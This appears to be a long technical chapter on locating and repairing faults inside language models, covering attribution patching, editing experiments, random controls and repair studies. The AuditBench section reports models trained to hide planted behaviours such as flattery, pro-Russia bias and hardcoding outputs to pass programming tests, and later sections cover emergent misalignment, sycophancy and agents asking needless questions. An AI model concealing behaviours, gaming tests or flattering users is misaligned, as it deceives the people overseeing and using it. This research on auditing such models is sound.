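Here δ is the change in the activation and g is the gradient, so g · δ is the ordinary estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The second-order correction simply adds the middle term to the estimate. The reliability score compares the sizes of the two:

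reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high score means the estimate is unreliable. Suppose attribution patching gives a component an effect of 0.5, and the second-order term is −0.6. Then the corrected effect is −0.1 and the reliability score is 1.2. The component appeared to promote the bad answer but may slightly oppose it.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the component itself (for instance, the curve that a neuron applies to its input). The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, which was worse than making no correction.

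Such an error can move a component down the ranking. In one test, GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. An attention head that detects repeated words had the 7th-largest effect of 144 heads under activation patching. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3. The correction moved it up to 12th.

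The improvement varies a lot. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the change in activation into five smaller changes and corrects each.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
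| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The corrected estimates were still poor on factual recall. In Pythia, the activation changed so much that a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

The warning score also raises many false alarms. In Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all the components tested, and only about a third of those flags were correct.

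The correction also doesn't replace a real test. It takes one forward and two backward passes for each component on each prompt, while activation patching takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. For a short list of suspects, a developer may as well patch. The reliability score is more useful for deciding which components further down the list to patch as well, but it can still miss some. In the earlier example of a later component that stays fully on until its input falls below 1, both the slope and its rate of change are zero at an input of 5, so a one-step correction adds nothing. A multi-step version might detect the switch if one of its steps lands near it.

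The results for latents are more encouraging. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2, and the ordinary gradient estimates already had a correlation above 0.999 with real patching. Changing one latent alters the activation much less than replacing a whole layer's output does. The gradient estimate may also be a minor source of error for latent attribution in large models, but a test of one small model on one task can't establish that.

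### What a successful edit shows

To confirm that a component is the source of a behavior, many researchers edit that component. If the behavior changes, the tool that identified the component seems to have been right.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues cast early doubt on this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the words naming its subject so that the model could no longer recall the fact. They then restored the original activations at a few neighboring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME at various layers to overwrite each fact with a false one, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

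Edits did not work best at the layers that tracing identified, although they should have if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At the layer ROME normally edits, tracing results and edit success had a slightly negative correlation.

ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This can't fully explain why tracing predicted so little, because in other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it, the layer explained much less of the variation and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows where the model carries a fact as it works, which is a different question from where an edit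 can override it.

Their result leaves open whether a successful edit to the named component is still some evidence that the component caused the failure. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by trying the same edits elsewhere in the model.

They repeated a well-known experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's activations whether an answer was truthful. They treated the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers as the location of truthfulness. They then edited the model by adding a fixed direction to each of these heads, based on the difference between the head's average activations for truthful and for false answers. They scored the edited model by multiplying ratings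 of how truthful and how informative its answers were, so that it couldn't score well with truthful but uninformative answers.

For comparison, they edited 16 random heads in the same way, and repeated this 16 times. Editing the named heads worked far better (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most readers would take this as strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the named heads.

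Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. A head whose activations barely separate truthful from false answers gets a poorly estimated direction, so its edit may fail even if a better one would work. They therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location by training the model to prefer truthful answers over false ones, while allowing the training to change only the contribution of the chosen heads.

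With these optimized edits, the 16 named heads did about as well as the same training with no restriction on heads. The random sets, which had looked useless before, often did just as well.

Wang and Veitch also tested single heads, because a defender of localization could argue that 16 heads give the training enough room to impose almost any behavior. They drew 24 heads at random and optimized an edit for each. Five of the edits matched the unrestricted training, and none of those five heads had a high-accuracy classifier. If that sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well.

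This refutes the inference that if an edit at some place produces the desired behavior, the behavior must be located there. An optimized edit can introduce the behavior at a place that previously had little to do with it, much as a programmer can make the median function pass its test by setting m just before line 12. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the general point that such an intervention causes the change but doesn't confirm an explanation of how the unmodified model worked.

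Location may still matter in some cases. In this experiment, 19 of the 24 single heads did not match the unrestricted training, and the named heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The experiment also covers only one model and one very broad behavior. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) trained edits at selected heads of models that compare two images, and at control heads that paid similar attention to the other image. In one of four comparisons, the control heads recovered about 40 percent of the selected heads' advantage over random heads. In the other three, they did about as well as random heads.

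It also doesn't refute ablation on the failing run. Replacing a component's activation with its average doesn't add anything trained to fix the failure, so if the failure stops, the component's own contribution probably mattered. This holds only if the researcher chooses the replacement value in advance. Searching for the value that best stops the failure would make the ablation another optimized edit.

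### Comparing with random locations

Ablation still needs a random-location control, which applies the same intervention at randomly chosen places to show what the named place adds.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) gives a good example. The study selected the five heads of a 144-head model that mattered most for copying text, then ablated them on prompts not used for the selection. The average effect was 0.412 nats of log-probability, and a drop of that size cuts a token's probability by about a third. Ablating random heads had an average effect of 0.029 nats, and none of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the selected heads.

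The model clearly relied on those heads, but perhaps not specifically for copying, since ablating them also harmed arithmetic. The ablation harmed copying by 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, but 5 percent of random draws showed a difference above 0.163 nats. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can disrupt nearly everything that follows. The fluency latent had the same problem, and the random control reveals it here only because the study measured a second task.

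A single random draw is rarely enough. *Inherited Heads* (2026) steered an audio language model using five random sets of 29 heads, all matched to the selected heads by layer, and accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650. A researcher who drew only one set would have reported a large advantage for the selected heads if it was the worst set, and might have reported none if it was the best. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) considers one draw adequate when random ablation barely changes anything, but a researcher has to try several draws to know whether that is the case.

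The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. If the named component is no different from the others, it will beat all five random draws one time in six. Getting that chance below 5 percent takes at least 20 draws.

The random places should resemble the named one in everything except the property under test. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) replaced each selected head with a random head from the same layer and, in a stricter version, with one that also attended to images by a similar amount. For latents, a researcher could match the layer, the typical activation and how much the ablation changes the residual stream. Without that last match, a strongly active latent may score higher than weakly active ones only because removing it disturbs the model more.

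*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) applied such controls to a real failure, in which a model repeats itself without end. The study edited a few units selected by attribution and compared each edit with five random ones of the same size in the same layers. The selected edit left fewer loops than any of the random edits in several models, but was no better in others. When one small model reasoned before answering, it looped in 1 of 48 answers after the selected edit. This would have looked like a success without the random edits, four of which did at least as well. Only 69 percent of the model's answers ended normally after the selected edit, compared with 88 percent under the random edits.

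### A procedure for a language model

A developer who suspects a latent of causing bad advice could combine these tests as follows:

1. Set aside some of the failures before ranking anything, and run the tests only on those.
2. Choose the intervention and its strength in advance, and use the same recipe at every location.
3. Remove the latent from the failing runs.
4. Raise it in harmless runs to the level it usually reaches in failures, and no higher.
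5. Remove it while the model answers ordinary questions, to look for side effects.
6. Repeat all three interventions on at least 20 random latents matched for layer, activation and size of change.

Holding out failures in this way guards against choosing a latent that fits only the examples used to find it. The limit on strength is needed because pushing a latent to ten times its natural level may cause bad advice that the latent could never cause in ordinary use.

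The results might look like this, in an invented case with 100 prompts per test and one answer to each.

| Test | No intervention | Suspected latent | Random latents: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers on held-out failing prompts, latent removed | 60 | 15 | 57 (49 to 62) |
| Bad answers on harmless prompts, latent raised | 2 | 38 | 3 (1 to 7) |
| Correct answers to ordinary questions, latent removed | 81 | 80 | 80 (77 to 81) |

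The latent is far outside the random range in both directions and has almost no side effects. Removing it leaves at most 15 of the 60 original failures, so at least 45, or three-quarters, depended on it.

That still describes a group of failures. To examine a single failure, the developer can rerun its prompt many times with and without the latent and compare how often the bad answer appears. If removing the latent does not change the rate, the developer still has to check whether a backup component took over before concluding that the latent did not cause the failure.

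The developer should also publish the assumptions behind the conclusion. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, lists several that researchers often leave unstated. For example, they may assume that an ablation removes everything the model represents about a concept, or that the measured output reflects the behavior of interest.

A component that only relays a fault from earlier in the network can pass every test in the table. Removing it blocks the bad answer and may leave ordinary answers unchanged, and raising its activation produces a bad answer. To check for this, the developer can ablate or patch earlier suspects in the failing run and see whether the latent's activation returns to normal. If it does, the latent was relaying an earlier fault, and the developer has to keep searching upstream.

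## Whether a correct location helps anyone repair the model

A developer who has traced a failure to its source still has to repair the model. Researchers who use scores such as Top-5 assume that a better ranking makes the repair easier, but that depends on what people and programs do with the ranking. Software researchers have tested this assumption with programmers and with AI models that write code. Fewer studies have tested it on the internals of language models, and the largest measures something slightly different.

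### Programmers with a list of suspects

Most researchers who evaluated localization tools assumed that a programmer who looks at a faulty statement will recognize the fault and know how to correct it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, doubted this and gave 34 graduate students two programs to debug. One was a 2,403-line version of Tetris in which the square pieces rotated wrongly. The other was NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files. The students were told how each program failed and how to reproduce the failure. Parnin and Orso compared how the students did using a tool that ranked statements by Tarantula score with how they did using an ordinary debugger.

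The researchers expected the tool to save time, and to save more on the harder task. The more experienced students did find the fault faster with the tool on the easier task, but they got no benefit from it on the harder one. Most students searched the tool's ranked list for statements that fitted a hunch about the fault instead of working down it in order, so moving the fault from eighth place to third might not have helped them.

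Parnin and Orso contrast ranked lists with Whyline, a tool that lets programmers ask questions such as "why is this rectangle blue?" and shows them the statements responsible. In an earlier study with 20 people and two real bugs in a 150,000-line program, Whyline's users finished twice as fast as people using a traditional debugger.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, objected that Parnin and Orso had tested only two bugs in small programs, with students as participants and a formula from 2002. They recruited 36 professionals with three to four years of experience from two Chinese software companies, and chose 16 real bugs from Defects4J. Nine people worked on each bug. Three had a list with the fault in the first five places, three had a list with it in places six to ten, and three had no list.

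The researchers made these lists without a localization tool, by shuffling the statements that the tests had executed and then moving the faulty ones to the required places. On average, finding and fixing a bug took 11 minutes with the better list, 16 with the worse one and 26 with no list. Both lists were significantly better than none.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Parnin and Orso tested a real tool, while Xia and colleagues tested lists that always contained the fault. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, the best family of techniques put only about 44 percent of real faults in the top ten. If such a tool saved 10 minutes whenever it succeeded, as the worse list did, it would save time overall only if each list without the fault wasted less than about 8 minutes. Xia and colleagues also gave participants only the passing and failing tests, with no description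 of the bug, which probably made the work harder for the group without a list. They had excluded bugs that looked too easy or too hard.

They took the cutoff of five places from a 2016 survey by Kochhar and colleagues, in which 74 percent of practitioners said they would consider a tool successful if it ranked the fault in the top five. The timing results suggest that people can benefit from a less accurate tool than they say they would accept.

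In *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed eight practitioners investigating failures with a toolkit that included interpretability methods. The practitioners started with ordinary evaluations and compared several kinds of evidence before trusting any of it. How deeply they investigated depended partly on whether they understood what a method's output meant and what to do about it, and they rated the toolkit below average for clarity. A study of eight people can show where such tools are confusing, but it is too small to estimate how much time a correct location would save.

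### Coding models that repair their own programs

When an AI model writes a program that fails its tests, it can rewrite the suspicious lines or start again. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared these options on failed programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Each failed program received three kinds of treatment, with 16 attempts at each:

- The model replaced the lines with the highest Ochiai score and left the code before and after them unchanged.
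- The model replaced an equally long stretch of code at a random place.
- The model wrote a new solution without seeing the failed one or the test results.

Edits at the suspected place succeeded in 4.4 percent of attempts, and fresh solutions in 10.1 percent. For 40 programs, at least one fresh solution succeeded and every localized edit failed. The reverse happened for three. Fresh solutions did better in two of the three models, both from the Qwen family, and in a fourth model from another company, where localized edits succeeded 0.6 percent of the time and fresh solutions 11.9 percent. The third model, Gemma, showed no clear difference.

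The random edits separate the benefit of knowing the location from the benefit of making any small change. They succeeded in 1.1 percent of attempts, while edits at the suspected location succeeded in 4.3 percent on the matching set of programs. The pooled difference was statistically significant, but it wasn't significant in any single model, and Jha calls it only suggestive.

A localized edit averages 22 generated tokens and a new solution averages 371, so 16 edits use slightly fewer tokens than one new solution. But those 16 edits repaired only 6.8 percent of the programs, while a single new solution succeeded 10.1 percent of the time. This is partly because 49 percent of the localized edits reproduced the deleted code exactly, as the surrounding code led the model back to the same mistake. New solutions still did better when Jha counted only attempts that changed the program (11.3 against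 8.5 percent), and when the edits covered about five lines instead of one.

Localization was also rarely possible. Of 488 failed programs, 212 passed every test visible to the user and failed only hidden ones, so localization had no failing test to start from. Only 44 programs, or 9 percent, had visible tests that produced a usable ranking. Jha obtained the main results by adding hidden tests, which raised the number of programs with a usable ranking to 177. With visible tests alone, fresh attempts still did better, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

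These programs were single functions or classes, which are easy to rewrite. In a large project, the model first has to find the right file. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* tested GPT-5-mini on 500 real problems and took the true locations from the developers' fixes. Supplying files made repair 15 to 17 times as successful as supplying none. Some of that gain must come from having the code to read. Successful repairs were most common with about six to ten relevant files. Adding more lines around the faulty ones often made the results worse, and many problems remained unsolved even with the true location.

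Jha cites another study of large projects, by Al Awad and Ivanov, in which the share of solved problems rose from 44.7 percent to about 49 percent with predicted file locations and to 52.4 percent with the true locations. The predictions therefore gave more than half the benefit of the true locations, but the true locations added less than 8 percentage points.

The result that most directly contradicts Jha's comes from teams of AI agents. Jha reports that Luan and colleagues (2026) took 536 failures in which annotators had marked what went wrong, replayed each run up to a chosen point, intervened there and let the agents continue. This repaired 20.15 percent of the failures, while rerunning the agents without guidance repaired 6.90 percent. The two results may differ because the agents could change everything after the intervention, whereas Jha's edits had to fit between two fixed pieces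 of code. A developer who changes only one layer of a language model faces a similar constraint, because the later layers still process that layer's output as they did before.

### An investigator looking for hidden behavior

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether various tools help an AI agent discover what is wrong with a language model. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

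The researchers taught each behavior in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often revealed the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They did this either with supervised fine-tuning, which used only example answers that concealed the behavior, or with KTO, which also penalized answers that revealed it. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways to teach them and two ways to hide them produced 56 models.

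The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model in each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

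Seven of the added tools were black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue ordinary text without the chat format. Each of these three tools also has an assisted version, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. The seventh tool provides transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor.

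The other five tools read or changed activations. One listed the sparse autoencoder latents that were most active on general questions. Another, the logit lens, translated a middle layer's activations into likely next tokens. The third was an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words. The last two steered the model, one toward honesty and the other toward confession.

| Tool added to chat | Successful investigations, all 56 models |
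|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5 to 35.0 percent |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9 percent |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 percent |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6 percent |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2 percent |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0 percent |

The effect of the interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The next table gives the average over all five.

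| Behavior taught with | Trained not to confess with | Effect of the interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | Fell by 3.8 points |

Steering toward honesty lowers these averages. It scored 11 points below chat alone on the models in the first row, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51 percent. That is a real improvement, but assisted text completion reached 86.6 percent on the same models. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves readable traces, which may make these models unusually easy for interpretability tools. On the models in the last row, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

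The sparse autoencoder helped most with models that express skepticism about regulating AI when they discuss particular laws. On the model from the first row, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see the active latents. Several latents responded to AI governance and to criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy until the pattern became clear. But on the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle and 15 times each with assisted prefilling and assisted text completion. Across all the models, the sparse autoencoder helped little.

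Sheshadri and colleagues had refined the tools by checking whether their output contained useful information about the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on that check often failed to help the agent, for three reasons.

One problem was that the agent didn't use these tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. When it prefilled an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted tools avoided this problem by generating varied prompts themselves.

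Noise was another problem. With transcripts from Petri, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and spent much of that questioning on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Steering models toward honesty produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those too.

The agent also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder provided a strong clue, a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Parnin and Orso's students had a comparable difficulty, since a programmer can know which line is faulty without knowing what is wrong with it.

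AuditBench scores whether the agent can name the behavior, not whether a tool located the cause. An agent that notices flattery in an ordinary chat gets full credit without learning anything about the model's internals. A developer with a failure report already knows the behavior and wants to know which component produces it, which the black-box tools that performed best here can't directly show. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a correct location would help with repair, but they do show that a developer shouldn't assume relevant internal evidence is useful.

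The comparison also didn't hold computation equal. The 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, and the assisted tools used a second model and many extra queries. That extra computation may account for some of assisted text completion's lead.

### Editing selected neurons and weights

Other researchers have tested repair directly by selecting part of a model, changing it and counting how many failures disappear. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, a tool for repairing models that write code. The researchers define a failure as a case where the model's most likely next token is wrong.

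STAR scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient. A high activation suggests that the neuron contributed to the wrong token, and a steep gradient suggests that changing it would help. The tool can also switch off one layer at a time and restrict the repair to the layers whose removal changes the loss most. It then calculates the shift in the model's internal state needed to favor the correct token, and solves for a weight change that would produce it. The gradient determines which of these changes to apply.

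A tool that updates only selected neurons raised CodeLlama-7B's share of correct tokens from 76.6 to 94.9 percent on a set of short Python tasks. Ordinary gradient descent, which updated every neuron in the same part of each layer, reached 90.9 percent. On OpenCoder-8B, both methods reached 99.7 percent, so selecting neurons made no difference. These figures come from the examples the tool used to make the repairs, so they don't measure how well the repaired models handle new ones.

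A separate test measured how a repair affects other prompts. Generalization is how strongly the repair carries over to prompts with the same correct token. Specificity is how little it affects unrelated prompts, with a value near 1 meaning almost no change. The trade-off between the two was steep for CodeLlama-7B.

| Repair method | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 |
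| STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| STAR, restricted by layer | 0.459 | 0.586 |
| STAR, restricted to far fewer neurons | 0.011 | 0.987 |

The most restricted version did almost no damage elsewhere, but the repair also generalized to almost no other cases. Gu and colleagues describe a model that had to write a command for submitting a job. After the repair corrected a token that should have been "job", the model also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it was wrong. They didn't test STAR on randomly chosen neurons, so its success doesn't show that the selected neurons were better places to edit.

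*REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) did include a random control. The tool repairs image classifiers that use the same basic architecture as language models. For each of 18 kinds of mistake, such as confusing one particular class with another, it selects weights in the last layer's feed-forward part. A neuron scores high if it is strongly active on the misclassified images and its activity varies differently on them than on correctly classified ones. To score each weight connected to a neuron, the tool multiplies the neuron's score by the weight's influence on the output and by the gradient of the loss. A search procedure then tries new values for the 472 highest-scoring weights, about 0.01 percent of the weights in that part.

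RepTran corrected 74.7 percent of the targeted mistakes on images it hadn't used for the repair, while searching over 472 random weights corrected 8.3 percent. The choice of weights clearly mattered, but another method did about as well with the same number of mostly different weights. The median Jaccard overlap between the two selections was 0.13. The weights RepTran selected are therefore good places to make a correction, but probably not the only ones. Fine-tuning the whole feed-forward part of the last layer corrected slightly more mistakes in much less time, although on average it also broke more correct answers.

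On average, RepTran broke 1.5 percent of the answers that had been correct, and 5.7 percent in the worst case. Even a small rate can mean many broken answers, because a good classifier starts with so many correct ones. In one test, the repair corrected 20 of 21 targeted mistakes but broke 0.9 percent of about 9,100 correct answers, or roughly 80. In the worst case, it corrected about 12 mistakes and broke nearly 500 correct answers. The repair may also have corrected some mistakes outside the target, which these figures don't include. Even so, a developer who saw only the percentages could easily accept a repair that made the classifier worse.

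### A correct location and an unsuccessful edit

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) covers the whole sequence from failure to repair in language-model agents. An agent received a request such as "ship the Sam draft" and a list of three items. It could act, or ask a question if the request was ambiguous. Many models asked even when only one item fitted. A supervisor who has to answer an unnecessary question effectively marks when the model went wrong, and the researchers wanted to use those marks to find the cause. They had no records from real supervisors, so they wrote a rule that decides when a person would step in, and two human annotators agreed closely with it.

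Only five of 13 model families were suitable, because the method needs a model that sometimes asks unnecessarily and sometimes acts on clear requests. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the model would ask, which gave them a direction that separated asking from acting. They then shifted the activations along that direction and checked whether the decision changed.

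In all five families, applying the shift at a particular layer turned most unnecessary questions into actions, with success rates from 72 to 100 percent. Random directions changed at most one decision in 74, but they received a milder version of the treatment, so the comparison is not entirely fair. With the milder version, the learned direction changed 12 to 20 percent of the decisions in four families and 75 percent in the fifth, still far more than the random directions did.

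The researchers also found a direction that indicated whether the model represented the request as ambiguous. In four families, the model usually represented the request as clear and asked for clarification anyway. This evidence helped rule out the obvious repair, training those models to recognize ambiguity better, because they could already do this.

Steering worked as a repair in Qwen2.5-3B, the family the researchers tested most thoroughly. They shifted the activations only when the model represented the request as clear but was about to ask a question. In three trials of 200 requests, total failures fell from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17 and from 95 to 16. When the researchers tried a black-box alternative, instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions, the simulated supervisor had to step in more often.

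The results were very different when the researchers tried to make the correction permanent. They fine-tuned each model on the supervisor's corrections in two ways, once allowing changes only to the layers around the identified location and once allowing changes to every layer. To pass, the edited model had to halve both the number of interventions and the supervisor's overall workload. It could lose no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions and no more than 5 points on a general test.

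| Model family | Trials passed, identified layers only | Trials passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Restricting the edit to the identified layers passed 4 of 13 trials, and ordinary fine-tuning passed 9. In Gemma, the restricted edit produced a model that never asked questions, even when the request was ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which method would do better in a new model family, but both failed. One rule used the geometry of the directions, and the other also used layer depth.

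Location did help in Qwen, where ordinary fine-tuning lost too many useful questions and the restricted edit didn't. But the researchers did not train an equally large group of layers elsewhere, so the benefit could come from changing fewer weights rather than the right ones. The artificial setting and the five small or medium-sized models also limit how far the results apply. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that a place where an intervention works is also the best place for a permanent repair.

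An earlier problem in the same project came from the software surrounding the model. In 45 to 67 percent of runs, the agent asked a question, received the answer and asked again, because the software left the agent's own question out of the next prompt. Once the researchers included it, the problem disappeared in both models they checked. A search for the responsible neurons would probably have found something to edit, even though the weights were not at fault.

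### How to test whether the location helps

None of these experiments compares repairers who are given the true location of a fault inside a language model with repairers who aren't. Xia and colleagues did the equivalent for programs by constructing lists that always contained the fault. A researcher could do the same with the invented model that recommends a brand of tea for headaches, because its fault is known to be in layer 12 of 24.

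The repairers could be people or AI agents. Each would receive the failing prompts, along with either no location, the list from a localization tool, the true layer, or a wrong layer presented as the likely cause. The last group would show how much a mistaken diagnosis hinders repair. It would also control for the possibility that any suggestion helps simply by encouraging a small edit.

Every group needs the same budget. The researcher should report both the number of attempts and the compute because, as Jha's experiment shows, a localized edit can look efficient on one measure and poor on the other. The total should include running the localization tool, the queries it makes and any second model that assists it. If training a sparse autoencoder takes a week of computing, the group without a location should get an equivalent amount for further training, or the researcher should state how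 many repairs would use the same autoencoder.

The group without a location also needs strong alternative repairs. It should be free to change the instructions, correct the surrounding software and fine-tune the whole model on good answers. A weak alternative could change the conclusion, as Zavattari and colleagues' results show. Steering easily beat an added instruction in Qwen, but fine-tuning every layer beat the localized edit in most families.

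To check for damage, the researcher should test the repaired models on three sets of prompts that the repairers haven't seen:

- Headache questions in new wording, to see whether the repair carries over.
- Questions that are close to the failure but deserve the old behavior, such as a request to compare brands of tea.
- Ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, with the number of newly wrong answers reported next to the number of failures repaired.

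The results below are a made-up example with 40 repairers in each group. A repair counts as successful only if it passes the first two checks.

| Help received | Successful repairs | Newly wrong answers per 1,000 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No location | 18 of 40 | 14 |
| List from the tool | 22 of 40 | 12 |
| True layer | 30 of 40 | 6 |
| Wrong layer | 13 of 40 | 19 |

Naming the true layer adds 12 successful repairs, roughly the most that any tool for naming layers could add on this task. The tool adds a third as many. Naming a wrong layer reduces successful repairs by five, so a tool that names a single layer would have to be right at least 29 percent of the time to gain more repairs than it loses. If naming the true layer had neither increased repairs nor reduced damage compared with giving no location, a more accurate ranking of layers would not help anyone repair this failure.

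## A published diagnosis checked against these standards

Readers of a published diagnosis have to work out which of these tests the researchers ran. The latent-attribution study by Dupre la Tour and Mossing is a useful case because they set out to debug a model's bad answers and checked their ranking in several ways.

### The two case studies

The first model had learned to give inaccurate health information during fine-tuning, and then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of completions, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. They ranked the latents by the difference in attribution between the two answers and kept the top 100. To see what each latent represented, they looked up the output tokens closest to its direction. These included "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the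 fourth. They cite nine of the first fifteen latents as related to misalignment.

They then steered with each latent separately, subtracting it from the misaligned model or adding it to a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. They did the same with the top 100 latents by activation difference between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

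The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of completions, attribution again found more latents that could steer the behavior.

The same latent had the largest effect of any listed in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 percent in the first case and undesirable validation by 40 percent in the second. These figures are presumably percentage points, since a well-behaved model starts near zero. Among ordinary texts, long political arguments activated the latent most. Steering with it produced aggressive text, often with violent or extreme rhetoric, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent.

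### Steering as the answer key

Dupre la Tour and Mossing knew what training had made the first model misbehave, but not which internal components produced the misbehavior afterward. They don't explain how the second model acquired its habit. In both cases, they use steering in place of a known cause, counting a latent as relevant if steering with it changes the behavior.

This answer key is partly independent of the ranking. Attribution uses gradients on completions the model has already written, while steering produces new completions that another model grades. But both concern the effect of moving activations along a latent's direction. A method that estimates this effect has a built-in advantage over one that only measures how active the latent is, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing themselves call the result unsurprising.

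A disagreement between studies is also hard to interpret without a known cause. Wang and colleagues found that a "toxic persona" latent most strongly controlled this kind of misalignment. The provocative latent appears to be different, judging by the texts that activate it. The studies may disagree because they used different models or because one method missed something.

A researcher could test the method by planting a small fault whose location is known. They could take the well-behaved model, add the directions of three chosen latents whenever a prompt mentions health, and adjust the strength until about half of the answers are bad. The method should then rank those three latents near the top. Failing to do so would be a serious failure, but success would be only modest evidence for the method, because a direction added at the same layer the tool inspects is easy to find.

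### What the top 100 leaves out

Counting the latents in the top 100 that can steer the model resembles measuring precision. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many such latents are missing from the list. Suppose 60 of the 100 can steer the model. The list then contains three-quarters of all such latents if the autoencoder has 80 of them, but 1 percent if it has 6,000.

Steering with random latents is an inefficient way to estimate the total number that work. Even if none of 1,000 random latents worked, as many as 6,000 of the autoencoder's two million could still work, at 95 percent confidence. Sampling by rank would be more informative. A researcher could test 100 latents from each of three ranges: places 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, and 10,001 to 100,000. This would show roughly where the ranking stops being useful, though it would not give an exact recall.

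The steering tests could also reject a correct answer. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines latents that became less active after training on bad advice. Several of these latents were related to helpful assistants and had a causal link to good behavior, so part of the fault may be reduced activity in latents that protect against misalignment.

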